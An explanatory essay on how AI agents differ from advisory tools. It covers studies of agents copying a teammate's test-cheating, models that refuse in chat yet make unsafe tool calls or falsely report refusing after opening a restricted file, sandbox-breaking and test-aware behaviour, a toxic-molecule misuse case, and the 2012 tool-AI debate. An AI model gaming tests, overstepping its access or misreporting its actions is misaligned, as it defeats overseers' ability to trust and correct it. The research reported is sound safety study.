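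When agents worked alone, 7% cheated in this way. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Agents that see a cheat might copy it because it seems to be allowed or because it shows them how to pass, and both reasons probably matter. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record labelled it as accepted, but most still copied it when it was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that had seen one still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and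 2 after two warnings.

How a model behaves alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The cheating also didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

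### The same model answering and acting

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared the same models as chatbots and as agents, because a model that causes harm as an agent might have given equally harmful answers as a chatbot. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with matching chat and agent versions. The model could only reply in the chat version, but in the agent version it could also call functions that would, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade.

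They then took the requests that each model had refused in chat and counted how often the matching agent version led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls among those refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 75% | 52% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 44% | 29% |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 76% | 23% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 63% | 13% |
| **Command R 7B** | 67% | 10% |

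A model has the same knowledge and abilities in both versions, so a difference in capability can't explain these results. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the agent versions mention particular functions, which changes the wording as well as the ability to act.

The low figure for Command R also doesn't show that it made good decisions, because it called a function for only 11% of harmful requests in the agent version, and every one of those calls was unsafe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) identifies the same problem in tests of agents that operate phones, where a model may avoid harm only because it can't work out what to press.

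A model can say it refuses a request and still carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six models they tested, with 219 cases even when the models' instructions emphasised safety. In an example from *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), a small Qwen model told the user it couldn't carry out a request after it had already opened a restricted file without the required approval. Someone who read only its final answer would have thought it had behaved well.

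This gap may come more from how developers train models than from agency itself. Gupta and colleagues point out that most safety training and testing concerns text. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) confirms that models behave much less safely when they receive the instructions and list of functions that a scaffold gives an agent. More safety training on tool calls might therefore help.

Safety reminders reduced the rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. All five models Gupta and colleagues tested are open and well behind the most capable ones, so the gap could be smaller or larger in the models most people use.

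### Is agency the cause?

The paired comparisons are the best evidence that a model can become less safe when it gains the ability to act. The other studies test only agents, so they can't measure how much of the problem comes from that ability.

Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold that Zhang and colleagues tested, how often an agent completed its tasks did not correlate with how often it exceeded its authority. This is some evidence that more capable agents aren't reliably better or worse behaved. Capability matters more for how much damage an agent can do, since a weaker agent might have tried to break into Hugging Face and failed.

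Training can also change an agent's behaviour without taking away its ability to act. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checked whether they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Such a large fall between two agents suggests that agency alone doesn't cause this behaviour. But some of the fall may be misleading, because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did.

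Monitoring finds misbehaviour much less often than tests that invite it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says they were attempts to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an independent goal. This figure counts different behaviour from the sandbox test, and monitoring can miss unwanted actions. But most completions in ordinary use probably give the model much less reason to misbehave than test scenarios do.

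Public incident databases can't be used to tell whether agents are becoming more dangerous or more people are using them, because they record incidents but not how many tasks agents perform. Suppose agents cause 10 reported incidents in a million tasks one year and 50 in 20 million the next. Reported incidents have risen fivefold, but the rate per task has fallen by three quarters.

None of these studies compares an agent with a narrow tool on the same everyday job. The designer could archive her newsletters with a mail filter that follows fixed rules. It would delete a receipt only if a rule covered receipts, and instructions in an email couldn't make it forward her invoices. But it couldn't identify which of 4,000 messages she still needed, so a fair comparison would have to count both the mistakes the filter avoids and the work it leaves for her.

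## How do the risks of tools and agents differ in scientific research?

A scientist who uses a narrow tool such as AlphaFold sees each prediction before acting on it, so she has several chances to catch a mistake. A research agent can choose a question, run the analyses and write up the result before anyone checks its work, so its mistakes are more likely to reach the finished paper. However, a narrow tool that only makes suggestions can still be dangerous if an expert deliberately misuses it.

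### One protein question, two ways

Suppose a biologist wants to know what an unfamiliar protein from a soil bacterium does. She enters the sequence of amino acids that make up the protein into AlphaFold, which returns a predicted shape and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The public AlphaFold database labels scores above 90 as very high and scores below 50 as very low. Most of her protein scores above 90, but one loop scores 45, so she ignores the loop. The rest resembles known enzymes that cut DNA. She makes the protein in the laboratory, mixes it with DNA and checks whether it cuts the DNA.

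In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) credit predictions like this with opening new avenues in biology and drug discovery. But the confidence score covers only the protein's shape. If the biologist pasted in the wrong sequence, AlphaFold could return a confident prediction for the wrong protein. The score also doesn't show whether the protein cuts DNA or is worth studying.

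Now suppose the biologist asks a research agent to find out what the bacterium's unknown proteins do. The agent picks 40 proteins, downloads their sequences and runs AlphaFold on each one through a tool call. It then writes code to compare the shapes with known ones, and reports that one of the proteins cuts DNA. The agent used the same narrow tool as she did, but she won't see the low score for the loop unless the agent includes it in the report.

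| Possible error | Who could catch it when a scientist uses AlphaFold | Who could catch it when an agent does the research |
|---|---|---|
| **The question isn't worth asking** | The scientist and her colleagues, before she starts | Usually nobody until the report arrives |
| **The sequence is wrong** | The scientist, if the length or species looks odd | A second agent, or a fixed program that fetches the data |
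| **Part of the shape is unreliable** | The scientist, who sees the score | The agent, if it takes the score into account |
| **The protein does something else** | The scientist, through a laboratory test | Whoever runs a laboratory test, if anyone does |
| **The write-up claims too much** | Co-authors and peer reviewers | The person who reads the report, and peer reviewers |

Errors in the data are a problem for agents. The computational biologist Laura Luebbert and her team asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When the team gave the agents a conventional program that fetches the data in a fixed way, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. For this step, it was better to stop the agent from deciding how to fetch the data than to have someone check its decisions.

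Developers can also add an automatic reviewer. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Claude Science has an agent that checks citations and calculations before returning the results. That should catch some errors in the middle of a project, but it probably wouldn't catch a badly chosen question. A person who reads only the final report also wouldn't notice a promising protein that the agent had wrongly discarded.

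A laboratory test is a much stronger check, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the report is. Anthropic says Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic published these figures itself, but two outside laboratories ran the tests. One of them, Adaptyv, lets both people and agents submit protein sequences directly to its automated equipment.

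Access to a laboratory could let an agent test its protein designs without waiting for a scientist, but it also removes a point at which someone would have asked whether to make the protein. Testing whether a design works doesn't show whether it is harmful, so the laboratory has to screen what it agrees to make.

### A narrow tool can be dangerous without agency

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily someone could misuse a model for designing drugs. The model normally proposed molecules and penalised those it predicted would be toxic. The researchers changed that penalty to a reward. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that in under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

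The researchers published the experiment as a warning and withheld the operational details. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so we don't know how many would be as toxic as predicted. But the experiment showed that redirecting the model took very little effort.

The model had little agency. It produced a list of molecules but could not order chemicals or run a reaction. It did have an objective, which would count toward goal-directedness under LawZero's definition, but people chose that objective and reversed it. Keeping a scientist in charge of every step protects against the model's mistakes, but not against a scientist who wants to do harm.

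*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* raises the same concern about models trained on biological data such as protein sequences. Abilities that help researchers design treatments could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. An AI designed only to predict could be misused this way too, so the main safeguards have to be control over who can use such a model and screening by the companies that supply the materials.

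Urbina and colleagues were experts who knew how to change the model's scoring and could judge whether its suggestions were plausible. Someone without their training would have found this harder, and would still have had to make the molecule, which the model couldn't do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI could save a malicious expert time than that it could turn a novice into an expert.

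### What chatbots did for 153 laboratory novices

A general language model might help novices more, because it can explain a procedure step by step and answer questions when something goes wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had very little experience of lab work.

The researchers gave all participants access to the internet, and gave a randomly chosen half access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They could use a fully equipped laboratory, but the staff gave them no technical instruction.

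Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Forecasters had expected 27% of the people with language models and 12% of the others to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all tasks, and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small harm and a substantial benefit. People with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers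 tracked.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to recognise these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

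These results suggest that the models of 2025 were much better at supplying knowledge than practical skill. That would limit what a malicious novice could do, but an expert already has the skill and can spot wrong answers. The trial is therefore not evidence that the risk from experts is low, and the toxic-molecule experiment provides little evidence about novices.

The trial also didn't test agents. The participants had to do all the laboratory work themselves, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once people combine language models with software that automates it. Agents could then make misuse easier after all, by replacing some of the practical skill these novices lacked. The models have also improved greatly since mid-2025.

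### How well do research agents do?

Research agents do best when a program can score their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, had agents work on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure in a small model without making it much less capable.

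The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't been optimising for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents hadn't just found a way to game the original tests. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and had to produce a method in a single attempt, so the comparison probably favours the agents. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

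In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a benchmark. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

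The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They came up with hypotheses similar to the researchers' first ideas, but rejected them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

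The agents also had plenty of warning that their papers weren't good enough. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the flaws the authors later identified. But the reviewer listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool. An automatic reviewer evidently isn't much use if the agent won't start over when a review calls for it.

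Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. If anything, the agents were quick to give up attractive claims that failed a test. But their reasoning was poor. After a few signals from inside a model proved useless, one agent concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Errors like this could mislead readers even if they checked every number in the agent's paper.

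Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's Codex, so the failures weren't specific to one model or scaffold.

The original researchers could recognise a poor answer because they had spent months on the same questions. Someone who gives an agent a new problem won't have that background, and could find it much harder to tell whether the agent gave up on a good idea too early.

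Agents seem to be weak on originality even when they have a clear score to improve. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on such a task without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method. Results were similar in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), where a coding agent repeatedly chose its own question and produced a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly good enough for a workshop but low in novelty. The choice of question wasn't entirely the agent's, because people set the research area in one or two sentences, which affected the kind of research it produced.

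AI can still do original work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that agents are solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems every month, and that most of AI's recent discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly. Someone who checks a wrong proof will find the error, but a badly designed experiment can still lead to a paper that looks sound.

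*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this worry to safety research, some of which involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe. Even agents with no wish to sabotage anything could make systematic errors on these tasks. If neither they nor people notice, a developer could be confident in a misaligned model. Much of this problem doesn't arise for the ten failures in the Anthropic study, because benchmarks already exist for them. But a low score for deception on a benchmark doesn't show whether a more capable model would deceive people in a new situation.

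### Who found the enzyme?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. An enzyme in this system sits beside a long run of repeated DNA, a layout similar to that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around a particular type of enzyme. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours without human input, the agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and produced 19 reports for people to read.

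An agent made the discovery by following up something its brief hadn't mentioned. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. A program written only to score partner proteins would not have examined the repeats. The agent was free to investigate them, though the same freedom can let an agent waste a week on a poor idea.

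It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the company's accounts differ. The announcement says the scientists provided only the initial prompt and did the laboratory work, but the technical report says they also directed the analysis after the search, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

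Some biologists doubt that this was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises their argument that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what it does. By that standard, neither Claude nor Anthropic's scientists have completed the discovery, because the laboratory tests showed that the virus makes short pieces of RNA from the repeats but did not show that the enzyme is active.

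A team at the University of Copenhagen had a different objection. Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had been sharing their research with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

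It is also plausible that Anthropic's agents found the pattern independently. The enzyme was already known, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told the *New York Times* that many researchers know about these systems. Even the most thorough literature search by an agent can't find unpublished work.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic holds the records of both the search and the training data. Publishing the agents' full trajectories would show how much people guided them, but not where the model had learned what to look for. Such a dispute is much less likely with AlphaFold, because it learned mainly from a public archive of protein structures and biologists don't discuss their unpublished ideas with it. A general model may be helping several competing laboratories at once, so each of them has to trust the company that runs it.

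Responsibility is easier to assign than credit. Anthropic's technical report has six authors, all affiliated with the company, who can answer questions about it and correct any errors. People also did all the laboratory work, so the agents never handled a virus. But the five papers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* are attributed to "Autonomous Research Agents" rather than to people. Anyone who finds a mistake in one would have to raise it with the system's builders, who deliberately left the research to the agents.

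## Would an AI that only gives advice be safer?

An AI that only gives advice would probably be safer than an agent with the same abilities, because nothing happens until a person acts on the advice. But the advice could still be harmful, misleading or too complicated to check, and turning an adviser into an agent takes little work. Researchers were arguing about advice-only AI, known as tool AI, years before anyone had built a general-purpose model, so we can compare their predictions with what developers later built.

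### Karnofsky's proposal

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals before anyone built one. Karnofsky asked why a superintelligent AI would have to be an agent. The institute's director thought he was wrong but agreed that the institute had never clearly answered the question in writing.

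Karnofsky's main example, in the passage reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but he saw no goal in it that would lead it to trick him into taking a particular road.

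In his account, tools and agents begin in the same way, by calculating which action would do most to increase some chosen quantity. An agent then carries out the action. A tool instead displays the action, its likely effects and other options that score well. He had written out the design a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which appear in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Slightly simplified, the program is:

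```
goal = work_out_what_user_wants(request)

for each plan in possible_plans:
    outcome = predict(plan, data)
    if outcome is the best so far for this goal:
        best_plan = plan

report(best_plan)
```

Replacing `report` with `carry_out` would turn this tool into an agent. Karnofsky thought that only the `predict` function would have to go beyond what people and existing software could do. Since nearly all software either worked as a tool or could easily do so, he argued that people should picture general AI as a tool by default.

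Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle, which is an AI that answers questions. The oracles he had read about had their own goals, so their builders had to either confine them or give them the goal of answering helpfully. He thought a tool wouldn't need to be confined, because it would have no goal beyond the calculation. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone. The distinction isn't firm, and in 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought of his design as a form of oracle.

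Karnofsky also answered several objections. One was that a tool might need more data, and collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could report what data it needed and why, and that people could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that its requests were sensible. If advanced AI had to improve its own code, developers could stop the process after a fixed number of rounds and keep the resulting tool. Someone might still build an agent to gain power over rivals, but he thought anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's theory of safe goals either.

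Karnofsky told Tallinn that tool AI would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was more worried about a person using it to take over the world than about the AI doing so. The drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules is a small example of this danger, since it only produced a list of them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that tool AI might be the best approach, but argued that it would be much harder to make safe than it sounded.

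Yudkowsky first points out that Karnofsky's program loops through every possible plan, which is impossible for almost any real problem. The program would need a clever way to decide which plans to examine. His example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. An AI that outdid people on harder problems would have to do original research and write its own code. It would therefore contain a powerful search for ways to achieve a goal even before it reported anything.

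The search itself might be dangerous. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software whose plan for finding an answer begins with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who might interrupt it. For this to cause harm, the software must be able to act on its plan while still searching. Karnofsky's design is supposed to prevent this by giving the program fixed data and letting it only calculate, but somebody would have to make sure it had no other way to act.

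Yudkowsky next objects that users provide little protection if they can't understand the advice well enough to check it. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A tool might also recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted.

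Requiring the tool to give explanations that people understand would give it a goal about the user's beliefs if it chose among possible explanations by predicting what the user would believe after reading them. Yudkowsky argues that "explain the plan to the user" sounds safe only because it leaves out how the program would choose what to display.

He illustrates this with an example from one of his readers, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Suppose the program scores each possible answer by what it predicts will happen once the patient has read it. With an invented price for the treatment, the scores might look like this:

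| Answer | Predicted result | Disease gone? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Take these drugs"** | The patient recovers | Yes | $2,000 |
| **"Rest and wait"** | The patient stays ill | No | $0 |
| **"You will certainly die soon"** | The patient despairs and ends their life | Yes | $0 |

The last answer gets the best score. The program has only displayed a sentence, and the sentence turns out to be true, so requiring accurate predictions wouldn't rule this answer out. Scoring answers by how good the result is could favour a useful lie, and scoring them by the patient's happiness could favour persuading the patient to take drugs. Yudkowsky claims that it is hard to write a score without a flaw of this kind, not that any one of these failures is certain.

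Karnofsky's program wouldn't fail in quite this way, because it scores plans rather than sentences. It might rank killing the patient as the easiest way to remove the disease, but it would display this plan, and the patient would reject it and ask for one that would keep them alive. A program would output the deadly sentence only if it chose its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky later specified that a fixed procedure with no goal of its own should display the plan and answer questions about it.

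The dispute is then about whether a fixed procedure can explain a complicated plan. Yudkowsky imagines two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A useful report would mention the loss of the music. But every plan has a huge number of consequences, and nobody could read a report that listed them all, so something has to determine which ones people care about.

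Karnofsky replied that programmers regularly solve this kind of problem. Anyone can read a route on Google Maps, even though few people could follow the calculations behind it. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for more complicated systems. The winning entry in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of finding out.

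Google Maps seems too easy an example to settle whether an AI that only gives advice would be safer. Drivers care about a few things that fit on a map, and they soon notice if a road is closed. A plan for reorganising a country's hospitals could have thousands of important effects, some of them years away, so its flaws could be hard to spot. Still, the plan would have the same hidden flaws if an agent made it, and the agent could carry it out before anyone had seen even a poor summary.

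### Would the best plan be to let the AI act?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that getting a tool to summarise its plans well was nearly the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagines asking a tool to prevent human suffering. If it listed "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", we could choose the second plan. A realistic plan would be more like a long series of emails, payments and computer commands, and we would have to rely on the tool's summary to know whether it would cure all diseases or kill everyone.

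Armstrong sees one clear advantage in having people carry out an AI's plan. If a tool told its users to kill one person after another, they would soon refuse, whereas an agent would continue. But a plan that people abandon halfway doesn't achieve its goal, so he thinks a tool that took their reactions into account would favour plans that they wouldn't want to stop, or couldn't stop until it was too late. He concludes that tool AI is only slightly safer than an agent.

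In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong adds that the best plan for almost any goal may be to let the AI act. A good plan makes efficient use of all the user's resources, and the AI may be the most capable of them. If the designer asks a chat model how to deal with 4,000 emails, for example, the most helpful answer might well be to connect the model to her inbox. A tool can recommend this without desiring power, and the recommendation becomes better as the AI becomes more capable.

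One reader objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop would do just that. Armstrong replied that the plan it suggested before stopping could still turn it into an agent. He is right, but the user would still have to follow the plan. An open request for access to the inbox is fairly easy to refuse. The argument is more worrying if the request is hidden in the plan, and Armstrong thinks a tool might hide it, depending on how its developers had programmed its preferences. Karnofsky held that a tool wouldn't have such preferences.

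Tallinn had already made the simpler argument in 2011 that someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which he thought was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He later conceded that adding the master program would probably be easy. But he thought the owner of such a powerful tool would have little reason to let it act by itself, especially after hearing why that was dangerous.

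### Gwern's argument from competition

Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to reach the destination without driving, and a trader wants profit rather than a list of shares to buy.

Waiting for people also limits how fast a system can work. If a person's part of the job takes a fixed amount of time, then however fast the AI becomes,

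```
maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that the person takes)
```

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. Suppose the text-only model takes one minute to recommend what the designer should do with her emails, and she then spends an hour doing it. Even an infinitely fast model would save her only one minute out of 61. An agent that did the archiving could save her nearly the whole hour.

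People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare the opening moves. Having a person check a chess program's moves is therefore no longer much of a safeguard, though chess is unusual because nobody disputes the goal.

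Gwern's second reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and we want to find its melting point to within about one degree. If we test random temperatures, we need roughly a thousand measurements. If we choose each temperature after seeing the last result, always testing the middle of the remaining range, we need only ten. Gwern cites similar theoretical results for AI systems that choose which examples to learn from.

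A system that learns only from a fixed collection of examples can't find out what would have happened if it had tried something else. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves of human Go players. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly. His examples include a model choosing which parts of its input to focus on, and a training program choosing which pictures to show next. Neither choice lets a model act in the world, for example by sending an email. AlphaGo's self-play involved real choices, but only inside a game, and people can use a Go program trained this way just to suggest moves. His argument therefore shows that some kinds of agency are useful for building an intelligent system, but not that the finished system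 has to act in the world.

Boaz Barak, who compared pretrained models to forklifts, replies that tools and agents specialise. He accepts that tools alone won't bring the same economic benefits, but he expects agents to keep getting most of their intelligence from a predictor that doesn't act.

If Barak is right, better advisers also make better agents possible. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that an agent that plans poorly could ask a language model for plans and forecasts. Without that help, agents might have gone through a period of being too weak to do much harm. Banning agents but not advisers could therefore make the first agents built after the ban ended, or in violation of it, more dangerous.

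### What developers built

The first general models that most people used, such as the early ChatGPT, were advisers. In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the old predictions about tool and agent AI had turned out. One reader thought both sides were fairly wrong, because the models were far more general than believers in tool AI had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". He had expected such general ability to require agency.

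Another reader said he would admit he had been very wrong if the best systems in 2028 were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, for reasons other than an agreement to hold back. Less than four years later, agents can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so the result of his test is already clear. When *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* appeared on LessWrong, a reader there gave Karnofsky credit for the early period but thought Gwern was winning in the end, which now looks like a good summary of the forecasts.

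Karnofsky was right that general AI could first arrive as something that only gives advice, and that developers can separate working out an action from carrying it out. A scaffold does this when it asks for approval before running a tool call. But the separation also made it easy to turn advisers into agents, and developers found this very tempting. Waymo's driverless cars, which people pay to ride in, are close to his 2011 example of a route planner connected to a car.

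His expectation that a tool would let people see its reasoning has proved less accurate. A language model doesn't normally compare a list of plans and display their scores. If you ask why it recommended something, it writes more text, which may not describe what led to the recommendation.

He did anticipate how people would come to trust AI systems. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he suggested that people examine a program's plans and carry them out by other means until the program had proved reliable, and only then automate more. Claude Code's users do something similar when they approve each action at first and later let actions run automatically. But each user decides when to stop checking, often based on a few dozen sessions, and the agent may later face a kind of task that none of those sessions included.

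In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler forecast separate superintelligent services rather than one general agent. According to *Book Review* (2019), he saw no reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go. AlphaFold fits his forecast, but most of the field moved toward general systems, and one language model can now translate, write code and explain contract law. Bostrom had given a good reason to expect this when he argued in 2014 that building special software for every task in a modern economy would take far too long.

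Gwern's forecast that agents would outcompete tools has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the shift from tools to agents to demand from users and investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google also promoted agents heavily. Tallinn deserves some of the credit for the forecast, because he predicted in 2011 that competing groups would try to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for people.

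Some work would hardly be possible with an AI that only gives advice. Putera quotes an account of a team of Claude agents that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents took a little under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 30 years to read that much text, and longer to act on it.

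But agents haven't fully replaced human involvement. Most tool calls in Anthropic's sample seemed to involve a person, and many products let users choose between approving an agent's actions and letting it run freely. Gwern expected regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking to slow the shift to agents, and doubts about reliability and security have slowed it.

The evidence on Gwern's claim about intelligence is more mixed. Training models to predict fixed text produced much more general ability than he seems to have expected from a tool, and most of the training data in *K2-Horizon* is still for prediction. This supports Barak's view. But developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning and agent data, which improves the models substantially. Prediction seems to have been enough to produce a good general adviser, though the strongest systems also learn by acting.

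Advisory AI systems did become agents, but mostly because people wanted agents, not because a tool recommended building them. Armstrong's argument about what a very capable planner would suggest remains largely untested, and it may not matter much in practice if people are going to connect the planner to other systems anyway.

Yudkowsky was right that people often prefer software that acts without asking. In 2012, he pointed out that a computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory and that factory robots don't make suggestions to workers. Karnofsky had mostly considered programs that people use directly, which gave him a misleading picture of software in general.

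The failure in the cheapest-cure example isn't typical of current models. A reader on LessWrong made this point with an old thought experiment about a robot that has to fill a cauldron. A robot that maximizes the probability of a full cauldron may flood the room to make sure. A robot running a language model would probably fill the cauldron and stop when asked. Another reader attributed this to training on human text, from which a model learns what people normally mean by an instruction.

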